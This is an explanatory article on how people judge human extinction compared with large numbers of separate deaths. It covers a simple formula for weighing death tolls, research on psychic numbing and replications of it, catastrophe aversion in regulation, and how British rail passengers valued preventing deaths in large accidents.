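# How the public judges human extinction compared with large numbers of deaths

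## What is being compared when extinction is set against individual deaths

Human extinction is the death or dying out of all humans. Psychologists and economists have studied how bad ordinary people think it would be, and whether they consider it worse than the deaths it would involve. The answer matters for public spending because governments have to weigh small chances of enormous losses against smaller losses that happen every year.

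An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive has 800,000 expected deaths, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If 800,000 people are certain to die separately and in different places, the expected deaths are the same. A person who cares only about expected deaths therefore has no reason to prevent one rather than the other.

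Someone might still think either case is worse. The scattered deaths could seem worse because 800,000 people will certainly die, while in the other case everybody will very probably be fine. The risk of extinction could seem worse because humanity would survive 800,000 deaths but not the deaths of everyone.

### Three questions that people run together

One question is whether each further death counts as much as the one before. If it does, 2 million deaths are twice as bad as 1 million. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) drew this view as a straight line. He drew a second line that bends upward for the view that very large losses are disproportionately bad because they threaten the survival of a community. Slovic thinks that people's feelings follow neither line and that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, a tendency he calls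 psychic numbing.

A separate question is whether it is worse for people to die together, for example whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses the case of the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. If any flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, putting them on one plane creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing both. Putting them on two planes cuts that chance to 1 in a million but raises the chance of losing exactly one of them to almost 2 in 1,000. The expected deaths are 0.002 either way, and the country accepts the likelier small loss to make the double loss very rare. Economists call this sort of preference catastrophe aversion. When expected deaths are equal, a catastrophe-averse person prefers a risk that spreads deaths over many small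 events to one that concentrates them in a rare large event.

The other case, from the economist Thomas Schelling, supports the opposite answer. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If the defective plane will crash, exactly one of them dies if they each take a different plane, while flying together gives a 1 in 4 chance that they all die. Each person's chance of survival is 3 in 4 either way, but a family that flies together would rarely leave a parent or child behind to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to take the same plane. People can therefore have good reasons to prefer that deaths be spread out or concentrated, and these reasons don't depend on whether a thousandth death counts as much as the first.

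*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) separates two reasons for thinking extinction bad. It would kill everyone alive, and it would also end the species and with it humanity's future. The two reasons lead to different judgments of how much worse extinction is than near-extinction, meaning a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Extinction is only somewhat worse if the deaths are what matters, but far worse if the lost future matters more. The philosopher Derek Parfit based a well-known comparison on this difference.

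A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. For example, someone whose concern barely rises between 1 million deaths and 100 million may still be horrified by the thought that there would never be any more people, while someone who counts every death equally may think extinction is bad only because so many people would die.

### A formula for keeping them apart

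Let s be the share of humanity that dies, so that s is 0.8 if four people in five die and 1 if everyone does. Write D(s) for how bad a person judges that toll to be:

D(s) = s^a when s is below 1, and D(1) = 1 + E.

A rule of this kind is a disvalue function. The exponent a describes how badness grows with the toll:

- If a is below 1, the person is numb to large numbers. With an a of 0.5, a toll has to be four times as large to seem twice as bad. (Some studies of perceived brightness have found the same exponent, Slovic notes: a light of four times the intensity looks twice as bright.)
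- If a is exactly 1, the person is simply counting deaths.
- If a is above 1, the person puts extra weight on large tolls. With an a of 2, twice the toll is four times as bad.

The extinction term, E, is the extra badness that the person assigns to extinction beyond the deaths of everyone now alive. It is measured relative to the badness of those deaths, so an E of 1 means that the end of humanity adds as much badness as the 8 billion deaths themselves. E could be zero or very large. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, and anyone who counted each of those lives equally with a present one would need an E of more than a million.

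A small example shows what a does. Compare 100 certain deaths with a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. Both come to 100 expected deaths. To score a risk, multiply the badness of the toll by its probability. (Strictly, the tolls should be shares of 8 billion people, but that shrinks both scores by the same factor, so plain numbers of deaths will do.)

| Exponent a | Score for 100 certain deaths | Score for a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | Risk the person prefers |
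|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | The 1% chance |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | Neither |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000 | The 100 certain deaths |

The person with an a of 0.5 thinks 10,000 deaths are only ten times as bad as 100. Because the 10,000 deaths are also a hundred times less likely, this person prefers the gamble. The person with an a of 2 thinks 10,000 deaths are ten thousand times as bad as 100, so the gamble seems far worse despite its low probability. E does not affect either judgment, because humanity survives in every case.

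The value of a does matter in the case of the 8 billion. The extinction risk scores 0.0001 × (1 + E). The 800,000 certain deaths are one ten-thousandth of humanity, so they score 0.0001^a if a person adds them into a single toll. If a is 1, the two scores are equal when E is zero, and any positive E makes the extinction risk worse. If a is 2, the extinction risk is 10,000 times worse even when E is zero. If a is 0.5, the certain deaths score 0.01, and the extinction risk is worse only when E is above 99. A person who is numb to large numbers can therefore think extinction is fifty times as bad as the deaths alone and still choose to save the 800,000.

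Single choices are hard to interpret. People who would rather prevent the extinction risk may care about humanity's future, or they may only give extra weight to very large death tolls. Those who would rather save the 800,000 may still care a good deal about extinction but be insensitive to how many people die.

Anyone using the formula also has to say what counts as one toll, because this determines whether dying together can change the score. The person above added 800,000 separate deaths into one toll before judging them, but they might instead score each death as its own event and then add up the scores. In that case, with an a of 0.5, one accident that kills 100 people scores 10, while 100 accidents that kill one person each score 100 in total. With an a of 2, the large accident scores 10,000 and the small ones still total 100. If the person totals the year's deaths first, the two cases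 score the same whatever a is.

Real arguments often blur these distinctions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose example Rheinberger and Treich discuss, imagined three environmental problems. One has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one will certainly kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would address the risk to 200 million people first, because he thinks their deaths would do much more than a million times as much harm to society as 200 deaths. In the formula, this means a is above 1. But someone could count each death equally and still agree with his ranking, because they expect a country to collapse after losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population.

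Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, combines the questions in another way. He describes value as a line that rises evenly with the number of lives at stake, then curves upward when the next deaths would make a group or species extinct. In this account, the last lives are worth more because of what disappears with them, which is a reason to think that E is positive but not that the exponent changes.

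### What the formula leaves out

The formula is a way to sort evidence, not a finding about how people think, and there is good evidence that people do not apply a fixed exponent. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the results were described as deaths, people chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and 78% took the gamble, as someone with an exponent below 1 would. When the same results were described as lives saved, 72% took the certain option, as someone with an exponent above 1 would.

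Risk analysts had proposed scoring an accident by raising the number of deaths to some power, usually above 1. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no function of the number of deaths was good enough, partly because people read an accident as a signal of trouble to come. On their view, an accident with few deaths can matter a great deal if it suggests that worse will follow.

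The formula also leaves out fairness. Rheinberger and Treich adapt an example from the economist Peter Diamond in which two people's fates may depend on a coin toss. In the first arrangement, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the second, one dies on heads and the other dies on tails. In the third, the same person dies however the coin lands. Each arrangement has one expected death. The formula can distinguish the first from the other two, but it gives the same score to the second, which is a fair lottery, and the third, in which the victim is chosen in advance, though most people would judge them differently.

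People also do not treat probabilities as evenly as the scoring does. Rheinberger and Treich cite an experiment on gambles with real money in which roughly 80% of 448 subjects departed significantly from weighting outcomes in proportion to their probability. This is a serious reason for caution about extinction risks, where the probabilities are often very small.

### How researchers put a value on deaths

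Much of the evidence comes from stated-preference studies, surveys that infer how people value something from hypothetical choices or payments. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) includes in this category contingent valuation, in which researchers ask what people would pay for a change, and discrete choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in cost and other features. The method suits outcomes for which, according to Johnston and colleagues, there are no data on people's real choices, and human extinction is clearly such an outcome.

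The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that, together, would be expected to prevent one death among them. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Estimates come from surveys or from real behaviour, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*.

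Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, which assumes that a is 1 and E is zero in the formula. At $10 million per statistical life, removing the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction and preventing the 800,000 scattered deaths are each worth $8 trillion.

An analyst who thinks extinction is worse than that has to include the extra loss somewhere in the calculation. In a 2004 book, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He deliberately kept the value per life high to reflect the horror of extinction, which makes a judgment about extinction look like a judgment about how much each person is worth. Rheinberger and Treich put the EPA's figure at about $8 million when they wrote. If that is the ordinary value of a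 life, Posner's total is 3.5 times the value of the deaths alone, which amounts to an E of 2.5.

### What people judge and what they should judge

Rheinberger and Treich say they are reflecting on what society's attitude to catastrophe "is, or should be". These are separate questions, and every part of the formula can be read as part of either. A psychologist can try to estimate the a that best fits people's answers, while a philosopher can argue that a ought to be 1, whatever the estimate, because every life has equal worth. Slovic credits Kahneman with teaching him to think carefully about the gap between how people ought to value lives and how they do value them. His complaint about numbing combines the psychological claim that the curve flattens with the ethical claim that the flattening is a mistake, and no experiment on its own could establish the ethical claim.

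The same goes for E. If a survey found that most people add nothing for extinction, that would not show that extinction is no worse than the deaths, and a sound argument that it is far worse would not show that the public agrees. Rheinberger and Treich write that the intuitions of philosophers and economists may be a poor guide to collective decisions, but that it is also unclear how to usefully ask lay people about the technical principles involved. Some of those principles also conflict. Rheinberger and Treich quote the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who concluded that a society can achieve only one of three attractive aims: keeping deaths to a minimum, sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophes. A survey can show which of these people would give up first, but not whether they would be right to do so.

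## Psychic numbing and the falling weight of each further death

In 1967 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described survivors of Hiroshima who said that they very quickly "ceased to feel". He called this psychic numbing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) looked for a milder effect in people who only read about deaths as numbers. They thought ten more deaths would seem to matter less when thousands were already dying, just as a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. They called this effect psychophysical numbing, but Slovic later used Lifton's shorter term for it too.

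Numbing in this sense is easy to confuse with several other findings. Suppose someone would give $10 to save one child:

- If they would give $20 to save four children, they show psychic numbing, and their exponent in the formula D(s) is 0.5.
- If they would give about $10 however many children there were, they show scope insensitivity, and their exponent is close to zero.
- If they would give only $8 to save eight children, they show compassion fade, and their exponent is below zero.
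- If they would give $15 to save one child whose name and photograph they have seen, they show the identifiable-victim effect. No exponent can describe this, because there is one child in both cases.

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also distinguishes concern that levels off from concern that falls. The difference matters a lot for very large tolls, because a numb person still thinks a billion deaths are worse than a million, while a person whose compassion fades might care less about the billion. *Compassion Fade* applies the term to feelings as well as to help, and predicts that warm feeling is strongest for a single identified person and weakens as the number in need grows.

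### Refugee camps and disease treatments

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, 54 undergraduates imagined they were officials of a small developing country and compared programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The others would improve roads or reduce unemployment at home.

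The students compared each refugee programme separately with the roads and jobs programmes on a scale from −6 to +6, where a positive number favoured the refugees. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. Nearly all the students then agreed that both refugee programmes would save the same number of lives. When the researchers next asked directly where it was better to save lives, about 44% said the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% said the large camp.

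Few students seem to have preferred the small camp for sensible reasons, such as the risk that scarce water would start a riot in a large camp or that the people saved there would catch the disease again. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, but several of them thought it was a reason to help the large camp.

The second study asked 162 students at the University of Oregon about sending a plane with water-purification equipment. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day wherever it went. The students rated the benefit of sending it from 0 to 8, and the average was 6.46 for camps of 11,000 and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. (These results leave out the 17% of students who thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

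The third study reversed the question. Another 165 Oregon students imagined running a medical charity and stated the smallest number of lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. They did this for three diseases with different death tolls. If each life counts equally, the death toll shouldn't affect the answer, but 65% of the students set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were as follows.

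| Deaths from the disease in the past year | Lives the treatment had to save | Share of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% |

Another 28% asked for the same number each time, and their median was only 100 lives. These students, who ignored the size of the disease, therefore put the highest value on each life.

The medians in the table fit the formula surprisingly well. With an exponent of about 0.25, cutting deaths from 15,000 to 6,000 is worth almost exactly as much as cutting them from 160,000 to 100,000 or from 290,000 to 190,000. That exponent implies more numbing than the 0.5 typical of brightness experiments. It is close to the 0.32 that Summers and colleagues (cited by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues) found when people judged the death tolls of wars. At 0.32, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about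 twice as large.

But the exponent of about 0.3 changes with how the deaths are presented. When Summers and colleagues described the same wars by deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost no numbing. The charity study found a similar shift when students could compare the numbers of lives saved side by side. After naming their minimums, they ranked three treatments that would save 10,000 of the 15,000, 15,000 of the 160,000 and 20,000 of the 290,000. Someone with an exponent of 0.25 would rank them in that order, with the 10,000 first. Only 16% of the students did, while 60% ranked them in the reverse order, from most lives saved to fewest.

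### Lives or proportions?

These results could also be explained by what psychologists call proportion dominance, a preference for saving a larger share of the victims. The tasks changed the size of the problem but kept the number of lives saved fixed, so the share of victims saved changed too. Someone might choose to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 over 4,500 out of 250,000 because 41% is a larger share than 2%, and not because a large death toll has numbed them.

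Proportion dominance can be strong enough that people choose to save fewer lives. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* cites an experiment by Bartels in which people preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920. Psychic numbing could also produce that choice, because if each further death carries less weight, saving the same number of people counts for less when the starting toll is higher.

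The plane study can separate the two because it also varied how much help a camp already had. The 1,500 people the plane could save were 45% of the sick in a small camp and 2% in a large one, which implies about 3,300 sick people in the small camps and 75,000 in the large ones. The plane would raise the share of need met from 5% to 7% in one large camp and from 93% to 95% in the other. It saves 2% of the sick in both, but the number still in danger falls from 71,250 to 69,750 in the first camp and from 5,250 to 3,750 in the second. With an exponent of 0.5, the rescue in the second camp is worth four times as much as the one in the first, and about three-quarters as much as a rescue in a small camp with little existing aid.

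The students' ratings did not look like this. Across both sizes of camp, late rescues averaged 5.73 and early ones 5.27, and the gap was no larger in the large camps. The size of the camp made a difference of almost two points. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues treat the higher ratings for late rescues as further evidence of numbing, and the direction is right. But the students seem to have responded mainly to the share of people saved. (A rating scale does not have to rise in step with value, so this is a reason to doubt the numbing explanation and not a refutation of it.)

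Proportions may also explain part of the identifiable-victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein tested several possible causes and concluded that the most important was the high proportion of identifiable victims that a rescuer can usually save. A child trapped in a well is the only victim, while a child who would die without a new road barrier is one among all the people who use the road.

### Feelings or memories

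Slovic thinks the curve flattens because people value lives by feeling rather than by calculation. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* distinguishes a fast, intuitive way of thinking that runs on emotion from a slower one that can reason and do arithmetic. A number that evokes no feeling has little meaning in intuitive thinking, so people don't use it when they decide. One person in danger evokes a strong feeling, but a hundred thousand people don't evoke a hundred thousand times as much, and may evoke less. Slovic uses this to explain why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one stranger can ignore a genocide. On this view, campaigners have to make the number evoke feeling. Activists lobbying Congress tried this in 1994 by placing 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol, one pair for each person killed by guns in America in a year.

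Some psychologists accept that feeling matters but think people may be able to feel more for larger groups. They suggest that people partly choose to hold the feeling back because caring about so many victims would be overwhelming or expensive.

Olivola and Sagara (2009), in *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities*, derived the curve without any special theory of emotion. Olivola explained the mechanism for general readers in the *British Academy Review* (2010). A person who hears of a death toll compares it with other deadly events they remember from the news or conversation. How shocking the toll seems depends only on its rank among those events.

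Suppose somebody remembers ten events, which killed 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 40, 300 and 20,000 people. A new event that kills 10 people is worse than six of the ten, so its score is 60%. If the toll rises to 20, it overtakes the event that killed 15, and its score rises to 70%. An event that kills 1,000 people is worse than nine of the ten and scores 90%. If ten more people die, it still scores 90%. The person is less sensitive to additional deaths when the toll is already high, simply because they remember many small events and few large ones.

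People are right to remember small death tolls as more common than large ones. Olivola and Sagara report that death tolls roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the toll makes events that deadly rarer by a roughly constant factor. If a tenth of events kill more than 10 people, a hundredth kill more than 100 and a thousandth kill more than 1,000, then the scores for those tolls, meaning the share of events that are no deadlier, are 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Going from 10 deaths to 100 adds nine points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one.

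If this is right, people who have seen different events should have different curves. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. People in India and Indonesia, where disasters with very high death tolls are more common, were more sensitive to differences between large tolls. Countries differ in many other ways, so their experiment is more convincing. Changing which deadly events people saw changed the risks they would take when lives were at stake. A fixed disvalue function cannot explain that result, which suggests that the exponent a reflects what somebody has recently read as well as what they care about.

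Slovic's account is partly compatible with Olivola and Sagara's. Memory could determine how shocking a death toll seems, and the shock could be the feeling that moves people to help. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. Placing shoes around the Capitol makes one toll more vivid, whereas Olivola and Sagara's account implies that hearing about large disasters more often would also help.

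### Which findings have held up

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two refugee studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that camp size accounts for, ignoring variation that other factors explain.

| Task | Original effect | Effects in the replications | Camp that people favoured |
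|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a water plane for each camp | 0.55 | 0.62 and 0.24 | Small in all three |
| Comparing refugee aid with roads or jobs | 0.14 | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 | Small in the original, large in all three replications |

The plane result is solid. The other result reversed three times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The original estimate came from only 54 students, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.28. Ziano and colleagues discuss two possible causes of the reversal, the format of the comparison and people's preference for their own country. For instance, a camp of 250,000 people may make a foreign crisis look serious enough to put ahead of roads at home.

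The identifiable-victim effect has held up less well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic on donations to identifiable and statistical victims. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an effect of 0.000, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.003. Lee and Feeley had estimated an average correlation of 0.05 from a set of earlier experiments. Maier and colleagues reanalysed that set and, after allowing for journals' preference for positive results, put the correlation at 0.002.

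In a 2005 experiment, Kogut and Ritov asked people to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight, with or without the children's names, ages and pictures. The results suggested that identifying details matter mostly when there is a single victim. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists a 2024 replication by Majumder and colleagues as failed. Among its 1,835 American participants, neither the number of children nor the identifying details made the predicted difference to how much people would give, how upset they felt or how much sympathy they had.

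Majumder and colleagues' result still counts as scope insensitivity, because people offered an average of about $3 out of an imaginary $5 whether the money would help one child or eight. But some of this may come from the $5 limit, since many people offered the whole amount and could not have given more to the larger group. People who felt more sympathy did give more, which is consistent with Slovic's link between feeling and helping, even though a single child whose face was shown did not evoke more sympathy.

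The evidence for compassion fade is mixed. *Helping one or helping many?* combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims had a negative effect on helping. However, many experiments show each person only one appeal. Recent studies have found that people favour larger groups when they see several appeals at once and can compare the numbers. In *Compassion for all*, Meier tested this on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many projects together. Projects that seemed to help more people raised more money, though the increase tapered off as the groups grew, which is consistent with psychic numbing but not with compassion fade.

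*The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that donations after real disasters also depended on how many people had died, but not on how many survivors needed help, even though the number of survivors in need is a better guide to how much good the money could do.

Concern often grows more slowly than the number of victims, particularly when people judge one problem at a time. There is much less reason to think that concern usually falls as the number rises, or that people reliably give more to a named victim.

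### From hundreds of thousands to billions

The deadliest disease in the charity study killed 290,000 people. Extinction would kill about 28,000 times as many. If the same curve continued that far, its exponent would make an enormous difference to how bad extinction seemed, even without a separate term for extinction.

| Exponent a | Where it comes from | How many times as bad 8 billion deaths seem as 290,000 |
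|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Lives that treatments had to save | 13 |
| 0.32 | Wars, by total deaths | 26 |
| 0.5 | Some studies of brightness | 170 |
| 0.99 | Wars, by deaths per day | 25,000 |

Both war exponents come from people judging the same deaths, so changing the wording alone moves the answer from 26 to 25,000. This kind of extrapolation deserves little trust.

Olivola and Sagara's mechanism gives a different curve, with a ceiling. Nobody remembers an event that killed a billion people, so a billion deaths would outrank everything in memory and score 100%, and so would 8 billion. On this account, people should see no difference between the death of most of humanity and the death of all of it, unless they care about something other than the toll. With a low exponent, the formula gives nearly the same result. If a is 0.25 and E is left out, killing 80% of humanity is 95% as bad as killing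 everyone.

Difficulty understanding large numbers could add to psychic numbing. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) found in four studies that people struggle with the difference between millions and billions. The studies were about government budgets, but people probably have the same difficulty with deaths. They did better when the researchers rescaled the amounts to thousands or less. A survey question about extinction can avoid the problem by saying that everyone dies, so respondents don't need to grasp how large 8 billion is.

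People who pay attention to the share of lives saved might care about extinction far more than the numbing curve implies, because preventing certain extinction would save 100% of those at risk, just as rescuing the child in the well would. Real policies would only lower the probability of extinction, but the plane study suggests that people may pay little attention to that difference. Students gave an average rating of 5.67 to a plane that was certain to work and 5.33 to one with a 60% chance of working.

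The falling weight of each further death may also not extend to extinction. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, suggested in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* that extinction puts people into a different mode of thinking. He thought that when people hear of tolls much larger than the tens of millions killed in the worst catastrophes in recorded history, and above all of the end of the species, they stop reacting as they would to a tragedy and start to philosophise. For example, someone who would never hurt a child may wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

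This is different from numbing. A numb person finds 8 billion deaths only somewhat worse than 8 million. The person Yudkowsky describes might find 8 billion deaths less upsetting than 8 million, because they no longer think of extinction as a great many people dying, and E in the formula would then be negative. A separate mode of thinking could also make extinction seem worse, if the thought of humanity ending horrifies people in a way that no number of deaths does. Slovic's line that turns upward when the last members of a group are about to die is based on a similar assumption.

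Yudkowsky based the suggestion on how he had heard people talk, and he reported no experiment. The numbing studies can't settle it, because the refugee and disease tasks stopped far short of extinction. They do show that people's answers change with the wording and format of a question, so it is plausible that people would give a different kind of answer about everyone dying than about 290,000 deaths. But people who sound detached about 8 billion deaths could also just have ordinary trouble with large numbers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about death tolls that rise through the millions and billions to everyone, and see whether the last answer departs from the trend. An experiment that compared a city with all of humanity partly addresses this question.

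## Whether people pay extra to avoid many deaths at once

The numbing studies measured how much worse a large death toll seems than a small one. People who run railways and power stations face the related question of whether to spend more per life to prevent deaths that would happen together. Most surveys suggest that the public would not support the extra spending, although many regulators have assumed that it would.

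In Peter Diamond's example, a coin toss decides the fates of two people, either so that both live or both die, or so that exactly one dies. The expected number of deaths and each person's risk are the same in both cases, and only the spread of possible death tolls differs. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the case in which exactly one dies.

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the narrower of two spreads around the same average death toll, and catastrophe acceptance as a preference for the wider one. The wider risk has to be a "mean-preserving spread" of the narrower one, which means it shifts probability outwards, towards both smaller and larger tolls, without changing the average. In the formula D(s), a catastrophe-averse person has an exponent a above 1. With an a of 2, the shared coin scores 0.5 × 2² = 2, which is worse than the either-or coin's score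 of 1. With an a of 0.5, the shared coin scores only about 0.7, which is better than the either-or coin's score, still 1.

Disliking variance is slightly different from fearing the worst case. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing 100 people, and another kills 8 people 99% of the time and 208 people 1% of the time. Both have 10 expected deaths, but the first has more than twice the variance, while the second could kill more people. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which to prefer.

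A multiple-fatality premium is the extra value per life that people place on preventing deaths that would occur together. If people score each accident separately and treat one that kills N people as N^a times as bad as one that kills a single person, each life lost in the larger accident counts N^(a−1) times as much as a life lost alone. When 100 people die, each life counts about 2.5 times as much if a is 1.2, and about 0.4 times as much if a is 0.8. Someone can want a premium without disliking spread in the possible death toll. If 30 people will certainly die this year, either in one crash or in 30 separate accidents, the year's toll has no spread, but the single crash might still seem worse.

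### Why regulators are stricter about large accidents

Nuclear engineers argued in the 1970s that society must be catastrophe averse, because people seemed to put up with everyday hazards while worrying about rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones. This is weak evidence that people prefer many small accidents to a few severe ones with the same death toll. They may tolerate thousands of separate road deaths because they never hear about most of them.

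Regulators also have practical reasons to worry about large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a disaster, which gives it less incentive to prevent one. A large enough disaster could also destroy the courts and insurers that would have to deal with it.

Several European countries limit how often a hazardous site may cause accidents of a given size. The Dutch guide value allows accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and the allowed frequency is divided by 100 for each tenfold increase in the death toll. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that accidents that kill 50 or more people should happen at most once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend the British limit to other death tolls by dividing the allowed frequency by 10 for each tenfold increase. The table shows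 each death toll multiplied by its allowed frequency.

| People killed (at least) | Dutch limit: once in | Deaths per year at the Dutch limit | British limit, extended: once in | Deaths per year at the British limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 | 1,000 years | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 million years | 0.00001 | 10,000 years | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion years | 0.000001 | 100,000 years | 0.01 |

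The Dutch rule treats each death in a 100-death accident as ten times as bad as each death in a 10-death accident, which amounts to an a of 2. The extended British rule gives every death the same weight, so its a is 1 and it is neutral about catastrophes. (The British figure for 50 deaths implies no weight on its own. The weight comes from how analysts extend it.)

Another type of rule penalizes spread directly. The regulator adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected deaths and rejects the risk if the total is too high. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of dying. The expected toll is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so with a multiple of 2 the risk scores about 3. If the same 100 people instead face a 1 in 100 chance of all dying together, the expected toll is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 10 and the score is about 21.

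Limits on accident size can produce odd results. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Evans and Verlander showed in 1997 that whether a site meets such a limit depends only on the accident size where it does worst. Suppose one site stays just below the Dutch limit at every size from 10 deaths to 1,000. At another, the only possible accident kills exactly 100 people and happens twice in 10 million years. Only the second site breaks the limit, although the first has almost ten times the expected deaths. Even someone with an a of 2 would consider the first site more dangerous.

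British Rail used a premium instead of a limit. From 1994 it valued preventing a death at £715,330 in cases such as single-fatality accidents on platforms, where people had some control, and at £2 million where a risk affected many people who had little control. If the whole difference were a premium for the number of deaths, a would be about 1.3 for an accident that killed 30 people. But catastrophic potential was only one of six factors behind the higher figure, along with others such as dread, lack of control and blame. The weights given to these factors reflected the judgment of experienced decision-makers rather than passengers.

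### What rail passengers wanted

In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people. London Underground then paid for research on how to value safety. It expected about half of all Underground deaths to come from accidents that killed ten or more people, so paying extra to prevent deaths in large accidents would have changed its spending considerably. In early 1994 the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes questioned 30 small groups of people who used both the Underground and cars. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes what they found.

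The participants read a statement that 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25–30 deaths in separate accidents. Of the 222 people who answered, 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich overstate this result when they report that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, because anyone who thought the two were equally bad should also have disagreed.

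Jones-Lee and Loomes also asked people to choose between two safety programmes that would cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths over 25 years. Of those asked, 23% preferred the programme for large accidents, 46% preferred the one for small accidents, and 31% thought they were equally good. People with a preference then said how many deaths the small-accident programme would have to prevent to make the two equal. On average, their answers made a life lost in a large accident worth 0.98 times a life lost in a small one.

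The researchers later decided that a simple average of ratios was misleading. If half of a group values lives in large accidents twice as highly as other lives and the other half values them half as highly, the average ratio is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 if the ratios are inverted. Their new method gives a score of 1 to whichever kind of life a person values more and a fraction to the other, then compares the average scores. With this method, the Underground figure falls from 0.98 to 0.79, which corresponds to an a of about 0.93 if a large accident kills 27 people.

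Philip Thomas, a professor of engineering at City University London, objects in *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* that this method favours low values. It does limit the influence of people with strong views. Suppose two people value lives in small accidents twice as highly as lives in large ones, while a third values lives in large accidents ten times as highly. The simple average makes a life lost in a large accident worth 3.7 times one lost in a small accident, while the new method makes it worth 0.95 times as much. How much a minority with strong views should count is partly an ethical question. But even the simple average showed no premium for large accidents on the Underground, so the new method did not cause that result. The choice of method matters more for the comparison with roads, where the new method cut the relative value of preventing a death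 in a small Underground accident from 1.51 to 1.16.

A more serious problem is that some participants doubted whether spending could prevent large Underground accidents, because their causes are so unpredictable. These people may have chosen the small-accident programme because they expected it to work better, even though they had been told that both would prevent the same number of deaths.

In 2003 the British rail industry abandoned its separate value for large accidents. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two later surveys, which had 1,033 and 1,957 respondents according to Jones-Lee and Spackman. Respondents compared programmes that would each prevent ten deaths, but from different causes, and the researchers then changed the numbers until the programmes seemed equally good. The combined results below are relative to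 the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident.

| Death prevented | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger in a large collision caused by signal failure | 1.18 |
| Adult passenger in a large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
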